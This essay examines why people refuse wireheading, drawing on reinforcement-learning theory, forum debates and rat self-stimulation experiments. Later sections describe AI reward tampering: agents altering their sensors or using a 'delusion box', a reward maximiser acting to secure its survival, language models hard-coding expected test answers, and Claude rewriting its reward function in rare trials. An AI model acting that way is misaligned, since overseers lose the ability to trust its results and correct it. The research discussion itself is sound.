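# Why people refuse wireheading: signalling, mistaken introspection and conflicting preferences

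## Wireheading and the puzzle of why people refuse it

Wireheading means producing reward by acting directly on the brain's reward system, without the events that normally cause it. A good meal or good news from a friend activates that system, but a wirehead activates it without either, in the simplest case by sending a current through an electrode. AISafety.info's introductory article *what is wireheading* describes a counter in the head that records how satisfied someone is with their situation. Wireheading turns the counter up without changing the situation, which is what normally moves it.

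In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that rats kept returning to the part of the apparatus where they had received a current through an electrode in the brain. They then showed that rats would press a lever to get more of it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, treats this as the original case of wireheading. The result contradicted a theory that animals act only to repair some deficit and end the discomfort that comes with it. Olds wrote that animals also work to turn brain stimulation on. *Wireheading*, a student paper by Taylor (2012), traces the name to Larry Niven's later science-fiction stories about people who have such an implant and cannot stop using it.

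When someone describes a device that supplies unlimited reward and asks people whether they would use it, they usually say no. This is puzzling because, if reward shapes what people do, such a device ought to be close to the most attractive thing anyone could offer them.

### What wireheading is not

Three neighbouring ideas get mixed up with wireheading, and people who refuse one of them may have no objection to another.

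In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick described the experience machine, which gives its user any experiences they choose, such as writing a great novel, while their body floats in a tank. A common objection is that the events and people in these experiences aren't real. A wire delivers the reward that a great novel might have brought its author, but doesn't simulate any events or people. Someone could refuse the machine because its friends are fake, but they would need a different reason to refuse a wire.

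Wireheading and Nozick's experience machine are easy to confuse. Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, presented his thought experiment as a variation on Nozick's, but his machine gives the user "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. The user and the machine are sent hurtling through deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. He reported that most people say no. His readers disagreed about what the machine offered. One thought it could provide such pleasure only by simulating a whole world with the user as its king, and would have accepted. Another took it to be a much cruder machine that would remove even boredom for the sake of pleasure.

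Drug use is the nearest thing to wireheading in ordinary life, and in 2011 the pseudonymous writer muflax called a successful wire "a vastly improved heroin". Heroin affects much more than the reward system, is expensive, damages health, and has to be taken in larger doses as tolerance grows. These defects are enough to explain why people avoid it. Refusing wireheading is puzzling only if the device has no such defects, so a person who refuses because the surgery sounds dangerous has not yet said whether they would accept a safe wire.

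A happiness set point is the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good and bad events. Raising it would make the person more cheerful on an average day, but a funeral would still hurt and a promotion would still please them. One participant in the 2011 discussion described a change in brain chemistry that left her "pleased as punch" in ordinary circumstances but still able to feel worse when things went badly. Wireheading in the strict sense differs from this because it makes mood independent of events.

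In a 2005 remark that Taylor quotes, the Dalai Lama said he would be "the first patient" for a riskless electrode that freed him from negative emotions, provided that it left intelligence and the critical mind intact. He may have had something like the milder change in mind, and given his proviso it is doubtful that he was accepting wireheading in the narrow sense. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending the practice, uses the word for both, applying it to any beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time. It is much less clear that people refuse wireheading in this broad sense.

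### Reward, learned value, pleasure and wanting

Much of the disagreement about wireheading turns on a few words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms.

Reward is the internal signal that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought came just before it. For example, a man tells a joke at dinner, the other guests laugh, and he tells it again the following week. The reward is the signal that the laughter set off in his brain, not the laughter itself. Reinforcement is the strengthening that reward causes, and reinforcement learning is any learning in which reward changes how likely the learner is to choose an action again.

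Learned value is the estimate that a learner has formed, from past reward, of how good an action or outcome is. A simple textbook rule for updating the estimate is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner revises. Suppose a woman expects the coffee at a certain café to be worth 4 on some scale, the cup turns out to be worth 8, and α is 0.25. Her new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (8 − 4), which is 5. The next morning it is the 5 that steers her towards the café or away from it, because the reward from that morning's cup has not happened yet. A person who has never had a wire has no learned value of this kind for it.

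Pleasure is the felt enjoyment of something, such as a hot bath. It often accompanies reward in the technical sense, but the definitions allow either to occur without the other. For example, a typist gets faster over months because hitting the right key strengthens the movement that led to it, but hardly anyone would call that process enjoyable.

Wanting is being motivated to get something, and liking is enjoying it. Someone who picks up a phone for the fortieth time in an evening wants to look at it but may get very little enjoyment from it. The same person may enjoy every walk in the hills and still have to be persuaded to go. Muehlhauser summarises laboratory evidence that wanting and liking use separate but overlapping brain pathways. Researchers measure liking in rats by facial reactions such as lip-licking, and wanting by how hard the animals work for a reward. Mice with raised levels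 of the neurotransmitter dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distraction better, but they show no stronger signs of liking it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, find chocolate milk as pleasant as before. In one experiment, rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives immediately wanted an intensely salty solution, although such doses had never been pleasant to them.

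These distinctions complicate the offer. As Sotala (2010) pointed out in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, surgeons could in principle wire a person to crave the current, to be indifferent to whether it continues, or even to enjoy every minute while wanting it to stop. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, a blog post, concedes that stimulation might produce a strong desire for more with no enjoyment, but calls it plausible that people could work out what they were stimulating and aim for pleasure, or for both pleasure and desire. A reader of Muehlhauser's post proposed the same fix and added that a proper wire would drive liking, wanting and learning all at once. Refusal of that version is the hardest to explain away, because nobody can object that it leaves out one of the brain's reward signals.

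### The exchange of June 2011

This version of the puzzle developed on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on rationality and artificial intelligence, where members had been arguing about wireheading for some time. In early 2010 one member, Wei Dai, suggested that people who have never felt it should be less sure that they do not want it. In his post, Sotala replied that if someone refuses the wire, gets it anyway and then wants it, the operation has changed what they want rather than shown that they were wrong before. In a post on 11 June 2011, Muehlhauser concluded that people desire more than pleasure.

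A week later muflax posted more or less the opposite complaint. muflax had searched the forum and the literature for arguments against wireheading and found them all weak at best. muflax doubted the idea of valuing things in the world at all, and asked how anyone knows that a feeling is a "value", or what the value is about. muflax compared such talk to a report of feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost, where a person notices something odd and attaches a very specific claim to it. In muflax's account of motivation, people predict which actions will bring reward, act on the prediction, and try something else if it fails. On this account, someone who wanted a thing, got it and felt nothing has simply made a bad prediction.

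One commenter replied that wireheading is death, because the person who walks into the room never again affects anything outside it. Another suggested that people evolved to enjoy knowledge, skill and charm because these give them power to get other things, and that a wire would supply the enjoyment without the power. A third had friends who would accept at once and saw no reason why everyone should agree.

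The most useful thread began with the example of a machine that wants paperclips and has no interest in falsifying its own count of them. The example was meant to show that a mind can care about the world and not merely about its own readings. muflax agreed that such minds are possible but saw no evidence that human minds are among them. muflax argued that human minds are not a random sample of all possible minds. They are reinforcement-based, and such minds "should always wirehead if they can", so people's refusal needs explaining. One explanation is that people make an additional, complex calculation about the state of the world, but muflax thought this hypothesis assumed too much complexity. The other is that unconscious signalling and mistaken introspection account for the refusal, which relies "only on mechanisms we already know exist".

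The person who gave the paperclip example responded to the word "signalling" by arguing that if a man consciously says he does not want the wire but unconsciously wants it, he contains two agents with conflicting preferences. On this view, muflax had sided with one of them as the real person without saying why. muflax replied that there is only one agent, and that awareness moves around inside it like a microphone passing through a crowd. Whichever part holds the microphone finds intentions whose origin it does not know and makes up a story to explain them. The other parts want rewards, but muflax suspected that they "are too simple to actually understand wireheading".

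That last admission somewhat weakens muflax's position. If the reward-seeking parts cannot understand what a wire is, they do not want one, and the part that can understand it refuses, so no part of the person wants to be a wirehead when asked. It could still be true that the reward-seeking parts would want a wire if they understood it, but that gives much less reason to call the spoken refusal false.

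muflax was more tentative than the slogan about reinforcement-based minds suggests. The post did not endorse wireheading, and its author claimed to have deliberately formed no opinion on whether to accept it, and took the disagreement of so many readers as a sign of having missed something. muflax also doubted that most people are against it, on the ground that the only evidence came from thought experiments that anyone could turn round.

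### The argument in numbered form

With the side issues removed, four claims make up the puzzle.

1. Reinforcement forms human minds.
2. A mind that reinforcement has formed seeks reward.
3. Wireheading gives more reward than anything else a person could choose.
4. People who understand the offer refuse it.

The first three claims together imply that people should want the wire, and the fourth is that they turn it down. Hardly anyone has ever actually had to make this choice, so the fourth claim concerns what people say, while the first three concern what they want. The four claims conflict only if we also assume that people who say no do not want the wire. Each explanation of the refusal involves rejecting either one of the four claims or this assumption.

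The signalling explanation rejects the step. Signalling is saying or doing something because of what it shows others about you, whether or not you know that this is the reason. *Wireheading Done Right*, for example, calls hedonism a low-status philosophy and suggests that people oppose it because doing so signals intellectual sophistication. In self-signalling, people are their own audience, and they choose partly for what the choice shows them about their own character. All four numbered claims can be true under either kind of signalling. Premise 2 even supports the explanation, since other people's approval is itself rewarding and people lose nothing by refusing an imaginary wire.

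If introspection is mistaken, what people say they want may differ from what they do want, even without an audience. This can happen through confabulation, which is sincerely giving a made-up reason for one's own choice or feeling. A woman who says that she wants a life in contact with reality may believe it completely and be wrong about what moves her. Wei Dai's suggestion is easy to confuse with this one, but on his account people report their present wants correctly, and those wants rest on ignorance of how the wire would feel. His account therefore challenges premise 2 rather than the inference from words to wants. Premise 2 would have to be changed to say that minds seek the reward they expect, whatever the true amount.

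The conflicting preferences explanation holds that only part of a person wants the wire. It treats the mind as a collection of subagents, parts with their own goals and some power over behaviour. Premise 2 may be true of some subagents, but others want to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, and the person refuses because these prevail. The explanation therefore rejects the assumption, implicit in the wording of premise 2, that "a mind" is a single agent.

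The simplest account says that people refuse because they care about things outside their heads. It rejects premise 2, or more exactly the inference to it from premise 1. Reward may have shaped a father's love for his children without being what he loves. Theorists of learning machines disagree about whether reinforcement produces minds that seek reward for its own sake. Hibbard reports that Ring and Orseau (2011) showed that reinforcement-learning agents choose to wirehead when they can. Tomasik (2014) thinks that agents may often avoid it naturally, either because they are not clever enough to know how or because they are clever enough to see that it would defeat their current goals, though he calls the argument speculative. Part of the difference may depend on whether a learner chooses by stored values of actions (model-free choice) or by predicting outcomes and evaluating them (model-based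 choice).

The remaining premises can also be disputed. Someone who thinks electrodes produce craving with little enjoyment will doubt premise 3, at least for any wire that surgeons could fit today. muflax's remark about reversible thought experiments bears on premise 4. If people who already had the wire would refuse to give it up, the recorded refusals may show only status quo bias, the preference for the present state because it is the present state.

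### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

The 2011 discussion shifted between what causes people to refuse wireheading and whether their refusal is justified, whatever its causes. muflax ended the post by asking for a reason why wireheading would be bad, which is a request for a justification. One commenter remarked that a neurological or evolutionary account of why some people decline might be interesting but did not seem to be what muflax was asking for. Further down the page, muflax did ask for such an account.

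Why people refuse wireheading and whether they are right to refuse it are separate questions. A man who refuses only to impress his friends may still be right if, as one participant argued, a wirehead uses up resources that could have gone to other people. That argument explains a refusal only if the person refused because of it. A convinced hedonist, for whom pleasure is the only good, can hold that everyone who refuses is making a moral mistake, but still has to find out why so many people make it.

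People's wishes after the operation do not settle either question. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* notes that someone who does not want the wire now might, after being forced to try it, want even more strongly for the current to stay on. That later wish cannot have caused the earlier refusal. Sotala also denies that it could justify the operation, and he argues this by describing a procedure he calls anti-wireheading. Surgeons rewire a person to suffer excruciating pain, cling to that state and try to get back to it whenever the pain stops. The victim would report wanting to stay that way, but few people would conclude from this that the surgeons had done nothing wrong.

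## Whether reinforcement learning predicts wireheading

Premise 2 of the puzzle is that a mind formed by reinforcement seeks reward. This could mean only that the mind tends to repeat whatever brought reward in the past, which is true by the definition of reinforcement. It could also mean that the mind aims at reward and would give up everything else it does for reward alone. The puzzle depends on the stronger claim, because a mind that merely repeats what brought reward before has no reason to want a wire.

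Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a test for the stronger claim. Someone chooses between eating a pizza without getting any reward from it and getting the reward without the pizza. Turner calls a mind a reward optimiser if it reliably takes the reward in choices like this. Whether reinforcement produces reward optimisers depends largely on how the learner chooses its actions.

### Before and after the first press

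In symbols, the update rule from the previous section is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the learned value, r the reward and α the learning rate. Suppose that a learner can either do its ordinary work or press a lever that switches on a wire. Work has paid 2 for a long time, so its learned value is 2. The wire pays 10, but the learner has never pressed the lever, so the value of pressing is still 0. The learning rate is 0.1, and the learner always takes the action with the higher value.

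This learner estimates a reward of 2 for work and 0 for the wire, so it works. Work gives a reward of 2, as estimated, so neither estimate changes and the learner chooses work again. It never tries the wire, although the wire would give five times the reward.

Now suppose that someone forces it to press the lever three times.

| Forced press | Value before | Change | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
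| 1 | 0 | 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.1 × (10 − 1.9) = 0.81 | 2.71 |

If the learner were forced to press only twice, it would go back to work, because it would value the wire at 1.9 and work at 2. After three presses it values the wire at 2.71 and keeps pressing without being forced. Each further press raises that value, to about 6.5 after ten presses and 8.8 after twenty. The value of work is still 2, since nothing has gone wrong at work, but the wire's value stays higher from then on.

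The theory therefore predicts that a learner of this kind will be indifferent to the wire before trying it and captured by it afterwards. The size of the reward makes no difference until the first press. A wire with a reward of 1,000 would also start with an estimated value of 0, though a single press would then be enough to capture the learner. Premise 3, that the wire gives more reward than anything else, can be true without affecting someone who has never tried one.

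The result depends on assuming that untried actions start at 0 and that the learner never experiments. If untried actions started at 5, the learner would press the lever on the first day. Textbook learners usually act at random now and then. If this one did so on one step in a hundred, choosing work or the wire with equal probability, it would press about once every 200 steps and reach its third press at around step 600.

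The theorems that guarantee a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour assume that it explores thoroughly. Turner points out that if these theorems applied to people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding supply of cocaine. They don't apply because people don't try everything, and trying every available action even once would soon kill them.

Steven Byrnes, who models the human brain as a reinforcement learner, made a similar point about addictive drugs in a 2025 discussion. Taking the drug changes a person's learned values, but they decide whether to take it the first time based on the values they already have. The self-stimulation experiments bear on whether animals and people become hooked once the current is switched on.

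This model explains why someone might never seek out a wire, but it doesn't fully explain why they would refuse one. The learner values pressing the lever at 0, so it has no aversion to pressing it and would do so if its work became even slightly unpleasant. People who refuse wireheading have usually never tried it and reject it based on a description. A learner that only stores the values of actions can't respond to a description, because doing so requires planning.

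### Planners that maximise reward

A planner predicts what each action would lead to and then evaluates the predictions. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two planners that differ only in what they evaluate. A reward-maximising planner gives an action a the value

Σ p(s | a) × p(r | s) × r

and a planner with a utility function gives it the value

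Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

Here s is a state of the world that action a might bring about, p(s | a) is the probability of that state given the action, p(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r in that state, and u(s) is a rating of how good the state is. The sums run over all the possibilities. The reward-maximising planner adds up the rewards it expects to receive, while the other planner adds up ratings of the world, and r does not appear in its formula.

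Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the program can alter its own sensor so that it always reports 1, the reward formula gives this action a value of 1, the same as certain victory. The utility formula values the action by the position on the board. Everitt and Hutter compare the two planners to the two sides in the debate about Nozick's experience machine, which the reward maximiser would enter and the planner with a utility function would not.

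In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out how sure a reward maximiser has to be before it takes such a shortcut. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and its surroundings and changes what the agent observes according to the agent's instructions. The agent's observations include its reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, so it can have the box replace every reward with 1.

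Let q be the agent's probability that there really is a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least q. Leaving it alone is worth at most q × r̄ + (1 − q), on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward if there were no box. Using the box therefore comes out ahead once

q > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If ordinary life gives the agent half the maximum reward, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If ordinary life gives it nine-tenths of the maximum, the threshold is about 91 per cent. The threshold rises with the reward from ordinary life, but an agent that is certain the box exists will use it unless ordinary life already gives the maximum reward.

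A person who reasoned like this would not necessarily lie in a stupor. Ring and Orseau note that their reward maximiser, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information about the world. They also argue that if its surroundings could alter its program, it would, under reasonable conditions, behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive. By the same reasoning, the person would first make sure that nobody could cut off the current.

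An agent can have a goal other than reward and still use the box. Ring and Orseau also considered one agent that pursues a fixed goal and another that tries to predict its observations correctly, and both use the box. The goal-seeker does so because they defined its goal in terms of what it observes, and the box can supply the right observations. To prevent wireheading, a goal has to be about the world rather than evidence of the world. Only the agent that seeks knowledge of its surroundings avoids constant use of the box, since a faked observation would teach it nothing.

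These agents are idealisations that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present much of their case as arguments rather than formal proofs. The bigger difficulty in applying the result to people is that the agent maximises reward by definition. The result shows what a mind with that aim would do, but it does not establish premise 2, that learning from reward gives a mind that aim.

### Planners that judge by their present values

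Tomasik suggests that whether a planner wireheads depends on which values it uses to score an action. If it uses the values it will have afterwards, it can get a high score by choosing an action that changes those values. This is harder if it uses the values it has beforehand.

He illustrates present values with a father who gives a weight of 1 to his own happiness and 0.5 to that of each of his two children. Suppose a wire would raise the father's happiness by 6 points but lower each child's by 8, because he would no longer look after them. The change is worth 6 − 4 − 4, or −2, by his present values, so he refuses. He may well expect to be delighted with the wire once he has it, but that delight is already included in the 6 points, and his future approval of the operation adds nothing to the sum.

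This protection is limited. If the wire raised his happiness by 20 points, the total would be +12 and he would accept. A planner like this refuses every wire, however strong, only if there is a limit on how much its own happiness can count, or if no amount of happiness would make it give up certain things. Tomasik's explanation is that people decline an experience machine because it would leave their other wants unsatisfied. For this to hold, he needs an assumption about how much those wants count.

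Hibbard found that he reasoned this way when he asked himself why he was not a methamphetamine addict. He predicted that addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife, and he counted this as a bad consequence because he values both now. In an earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he had argued formally that an agent that uses its present utility function to evaluate possible changes to that function will not choose to change it, and so will not delude itself in that way.

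*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) divides such planners more finely. "Hedonistic" agents judge each future moment by the standards they will have then, so they gain as much from lowering their standards as from improving their situation. "Realistic" agents judge the future by their current standards and resist changes to them, because they foresee that their later selves would act on the new ones. "Ignorant" agents also use their current standards but overlook that those standards may change. A man makes this mistake if he tries heroin, confident that he will still care about his job next month.

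Some researchers doubt that capable planners will leave their rewards alone. Yampolskiy's 2013 literature survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability, though many people thought otherwise. This conclusion concerns machines that can rewrite themselves at will, which people can't do.

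Most people probably do not have a complete list of what is good, and they learn what to value partly from how things feel. Everitt and Hutter studied a planner that similarly uses reward as evidence about which states of the world are good, rather than as its goal. If it treats every reward as accurate, it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser and would not refuse a wire. When it receives reward r in some state, it concludes that the state is worth r, so it values each action by the sum of the expected rewards.

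Their remedy is to allow the planner only those actions for which the reward it predicts matches the reward it would expect from its beliefs about what is good. Suppose the chess program can receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and does not yet know which positions are wins. It may give a position a one in three chance of being a win while being certain that a tampered sensor would report a win. This mismatch rules out the tampering, which Everitt and Hutter compare to holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge. Applied to people, the rule lets a woman learn from her enjoyment of a friendship that the friendship is good. She need not treat enjoyment from a wire as evidence of anything, because she knows in advance that she would feel it whatever her life was like.

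### The paperclip machine and the thermostat

In the comments on muflax's 2011 post, *why no wireheading*, two people argued about which kind of planner humans resemble. One of them described how the paperclip machine would choose. It lists its possible actions, predicts how many paperclips each would produce, and takes the one with the highest number. One possible action is to alter its own model of the world so that it expects an astronomically large number of paperclips. But the machine scores this action using its current model, which predicts that the alteration would produce no paperclips, so the action scores no better than doing nothing.

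muflax replied that this depends on how the machine works. A thermostat has no picture of the room and simply responds to a reading. A paperclip machine on the same plan would respond to its own internal count. When it simulated the tampering it would get an enormous count, which it would treat as an enormous success, and it would go ahead. A machine that simulated the world and counted the paperclips in the simulation would not wirehead, but this was the design that muflax thought too complex and expensive to assume in humans.

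The other participant answered that a mind which confuses its imagination with reality would be incapable of abstract thought, and that people can obviously tell the two apart, since they were having this conversation. muflax objected that being able to draw a distinction does not mean caring about it. For example, muflax could tell hundreds of typefaces apart without valuing any of them for its own sake.

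muflax was right about that, but the complaint about complexity is weaker than it looks. People need a model of the world anyway, to cross a road or to plan a dinner. The only extra machinery is whatever attaches value to the things in the model, and reinforcement itself may do that. Turner and Byrnes both describe how it could.

### Turner on what reward does

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a mind trained by reinforcement. In his example, you go for pizza with friends after work and take a bite. The taste sets off reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, thinking that the pizza shop was nearby, and deciding to take out your wallet at the till. These become more likely next time. You were probably not thinking about your reward system, so no thought about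 your reward system gets stronger.

But if someone approached each meal thinking that it was about to activate their reward circuitry, reinforcement would strengthen that thought too, and in time they would come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks that some people do care about reward in this way, but he sees no reason to expect it of most people.

Turner disputes the objection that a process which keeps whatever earns reward must eventually produce minds that want reward. He replies that evolution kept whatever spread an animal's genes but did not produce animals that want to spread their genes. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If a learner gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, the goal and red things equally. A wire gives a person reward without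 the things that used to go with it, and nothing in their past training shows which to pursue.

This would explain why people are indifferent to the wire, and Turner also explains why they refuse it. By the time a woman can understand what a wire is, she already cares about her dogs. She can foresee that she would stop caring about them as a wirehead, so she says no. On this account, she plans using her present values, which reinforcement gave her. Turner calls this his best current model of why people usually don't wirehead. The mechanism is plausible, but he has not tested it on people.

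His argument is mainly about learners that do not plan, though he expects similar conclusions for many that do. He accepts that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau modelled theirs, would pursue reward, because its inventor defined it to do so. But he doubts that any real learner develops into something like AIXI.

Language models provide some evidence about whether reinforcement learning makes a system pursue reward itself. They often exploit loopholes, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code instead of making the program work. Turner later distinguished this from seeking the reward signal, since a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without aiming at the signal. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude by stages towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in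 well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. In 2025, however, he conceded he had overlooked that language models read about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement begins, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking in these systems more likely than he did in 2022. Children become attached to people and toys years before they hear of a reward system, so language models provide only weak evidence about humans, whichever way that evidence points.

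### Byrnes on desires in the brain

Turner's account leaves open how reward could shape a planner's desires while the planner wants something else. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes the brain as a planner and a process that edits the planner's desires. If someone's desire for an outcome is 10 points and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the process lowers the desire. The process doesn't understand the world and works by rules of thumb, such as crediting or blaming whatever the person was thinking about at the time.

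The planner and the editing process together behave like a system that maximises reward, but the planner on its own pursues whatever the editing process has made desirable, such as food, friends or getting out of debt. Byrnes thinks the learned model of the world is mainly in the neocortex, and that the older structures beneath it do much of the editing. If he is right, the arrangement that muflax thought would take too many resources is how reinforcement works in any brain that plans.

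On this view, a person can find out how rewarding something is only by trying it. For example, someone might expect to be bored by a film the second time and then enjoy it more. Even a perfect understanding of the wire would not give it a high learned value. For the same reason, Byrnes doubts that anyone could become addicted to a drug just by studying how it works.

He thinks people can come to desire reward itself, either weakly or strongly. Someone with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things being equal, while someone with a strong one cares only about reward. If a wireheading drive is the same as hedonism, which he isn't sure of, nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. A strong drive would require everything else in a person's life to have lost its value.

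Byrnes gives two reasons why a desire for reward itself should stay weak. One is that the reward signal comes too late to receive much credit, if credit goes mainly to what comes just before an unexpected reward.

He calls the other "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating sweets is worth, say, 10. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain occur whenever she eats sweets. The sweets already predict the full 10, so if the brain adds up the predictions from everything she has in mind, the error is 10 − (10 + 0) = 0. The update rule multiplies this error by the learning rate, so the brain signals gain no value. Psychologists call this effect blocking. A wire would avoid this by producing the signals without the sweets, which would leave a large error for the brain to learn from. That fits the earlier prediction of capture after exposure.

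Byrnes also mentions that the brain may tend to give credit to simple patterns in what the senses report rather than to abstract ideas about the world, which could favour wireheading. He says he is still confused about how this works, so it is hard to know how much it weakens the other two considerations.

Byrnes's account also suggests why people resist some changes to their desires but not others. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if this reversed one day, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. A wire threatens both kinds of desire, so we would expect people with strong attachments to object to it more.

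### Foresight, weak desires and evolution

A commenter on Turner's essay argued that learners which plan and explore creatively could foresee what the wire would do without having to stumble on it, and pointed out that people keep inventing new ways to get close to wireheading. The commenter thought that society puts a good deal of effort into steering people away from these, and that the damage they do to people's abilities also discourages their use. This is a reasonable objection to any argument that relies on people never coming across the wire. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people decide according to their present values, because someone can think of a wire, understand it and still not want it.

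A commenter with a background in research on dopamine and decision-making argued that people do aim at reward but are bad at it. When they imagine entering an experience machine, they picture the suffering of the family they would leave behind. The picture is so vivid and feels so bad that it outweighs all the pleasure they predict. On this view, they refuse because they misjudge their future reward, and more capable people should make this mistake less often.

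Another participant replied that some very rational and capable people do the opposite when reward conflicts with what they hold most dear. The same participant had argued elsewhere that a consistent hedonist has to give up pleasure now for pleasure decades later, and so shows an ability to care about something other than how they feel. If people refuse the wire because they misjudge how they would feel on it, they should change their minds once convinced that they would feel no grief or guilt. If they refuse because they care about their family, that reassurance should make little difference, and a guarantee that the family would be well looked after should make more.

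Turner also concedes a point against any simple denial of premise 2. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. By his own test, they are behaving like reward optimisers when it comes to pizza. The defender of the paperclip example in 2011 had similarly mixed preferences, enjoying fiction but not being thrilled by the idea of a life with nothing else in it.

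A weak desire for reward, among many other desires, would produce this pattern. People's answers should then also depend on what they would have to give up for the wire. Someone who refuses to be wired for life might accept an hour if it left their other values unchanged. In Muehlhauser's version of the offer, the user leaves for deep space and never comes back. Accepting it means giving up as much as possible, so it is a poor test of whether people want reward at all. This leaves a weaker version of premise 2: reinforcement usually produces minds that want reward to some degree. That is compatible with most people refusing a permanent wire.

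In the 2025 discussion with Byrnes, one participant attributed the refusal to evolution instead. He didn't want to take cocaine, and concluded that learning within a lifetime could not fully explain human motivation. He thought such learning was too delicate to produce an attachment to reality. His example was a robot trained by giving it reward whenever someone presses a button on the wall. A rather stupid robot would be satisfied with videos of the button. A cleverer one would care about the real button, but one slightly cleverer still would work out that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and would go for the wire. If people reliably care about the real thing and go no further, he argued, evolution must have fixed that in advance.

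Byrnes answered that continued learning deals with the videos, because the robot would watch one, get no reward, and lose interest, much as a depressed woman switches off the jazz she has always loved when it does nothing for her. He also did not think that greater intelligence would lead the robot to short the wire, because wanting someone to press the button is not a factual mistake that a cleverer robot would correct. By the robot's own values, shorting the wire would destroy the best thing in the world and also stop it caring about the loss.

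Byrnes accepts that evolution matters. He thinks it works partly through learning, as when an inborn fear of heights teaches people to keep away from cliffs, and partly outside learning, as with the vomiting reflex. The two views differ on whether people learn to care about real things or are born with a disposition to do so. If the disposition is inborn, premise 1 is false as a complete account of the mind. If people learn to care, premise 1 can be true, but premise 2 does not follow from it.

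Evolution is very unlikely to have produced a specific aversion to wireheading. Tomasik suggests that natural selection would make animals find a drug less rewarding if they encountered it often enough, but our ancestors never encountered electrodes. An inborn aversion would have to be a by-product of a more general disposition, such as caring about children or friends and not just about the feelings they produce.

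## What animals and people do when their brains are stimulated directly

A learner that only stores the values of actions ignores a lever that stimulates its brain until something makes it press, and after a few presses it can hardly stop. Rats are good subjects for testing this because they know nothing about electrodes when they first encounter the lever. Testing what people would do is much harder, because surgeons only put electrodes into the brains of people who are ill, and doctors usually control the current.

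### Rats that find the pedal

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, put rats in a box with a lever on two consecutive days. For three hours, each press sent a current to an electrode in the rat's brain, and for the next half hour pressing did nothing. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Olds and Milner called their control over these animals "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" (quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The interval count alone does not support this claim, because a rat that pressed once in 30 seconds scored the same as one that pressed thirty times.

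*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes later experiments that measured how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Olds placed the pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening. With no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and then about five times an hour. If the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the best electrode sites the rate reached 7,000 an hour. After the first shock, a rat with a well-placed electrode began to search the box, sniffing in the corners and handling whatever lay in its path until it stepped on the pedal again. After the second or third press, it stopped wandering and kept pressing. Real rats therefore start pressing steadily about as soon as the imaginary learner that needed three forced presses.

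Whether a rat will work to get the current depends on where the electrode is. In one early experiment, Olds tried 76 electrodes at roughly random points in the middle and front of the brain. Rats worked to get the current at 36 of these points, avoided it at 11, and showed no preference at the other 29.

Olds suspected at first that the rats were not seeking the current but pressed the pedal out of some compulsion caused by sitting in a small box. He tested this by making hungry rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run on the first day took more than 100 seconds on average, and their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. Before each of these later runs they had received no current since the day before, so they must have been running towards something they remembered.

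In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at the other. Olds raised the shock to its feet until it would no longer cross. Well-fed rats endured far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food, and Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was sometimes at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. Monkeys may be just as determined. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, a review of this research, repeats a colleague's story about macaques that would not let go of the device that delivered the current. A mechanic on the air-force base eventually pulled it away from one monkey with a motor built to retract an aeroplane's landing gear. The story carries little weight because nobody has published the experiment.

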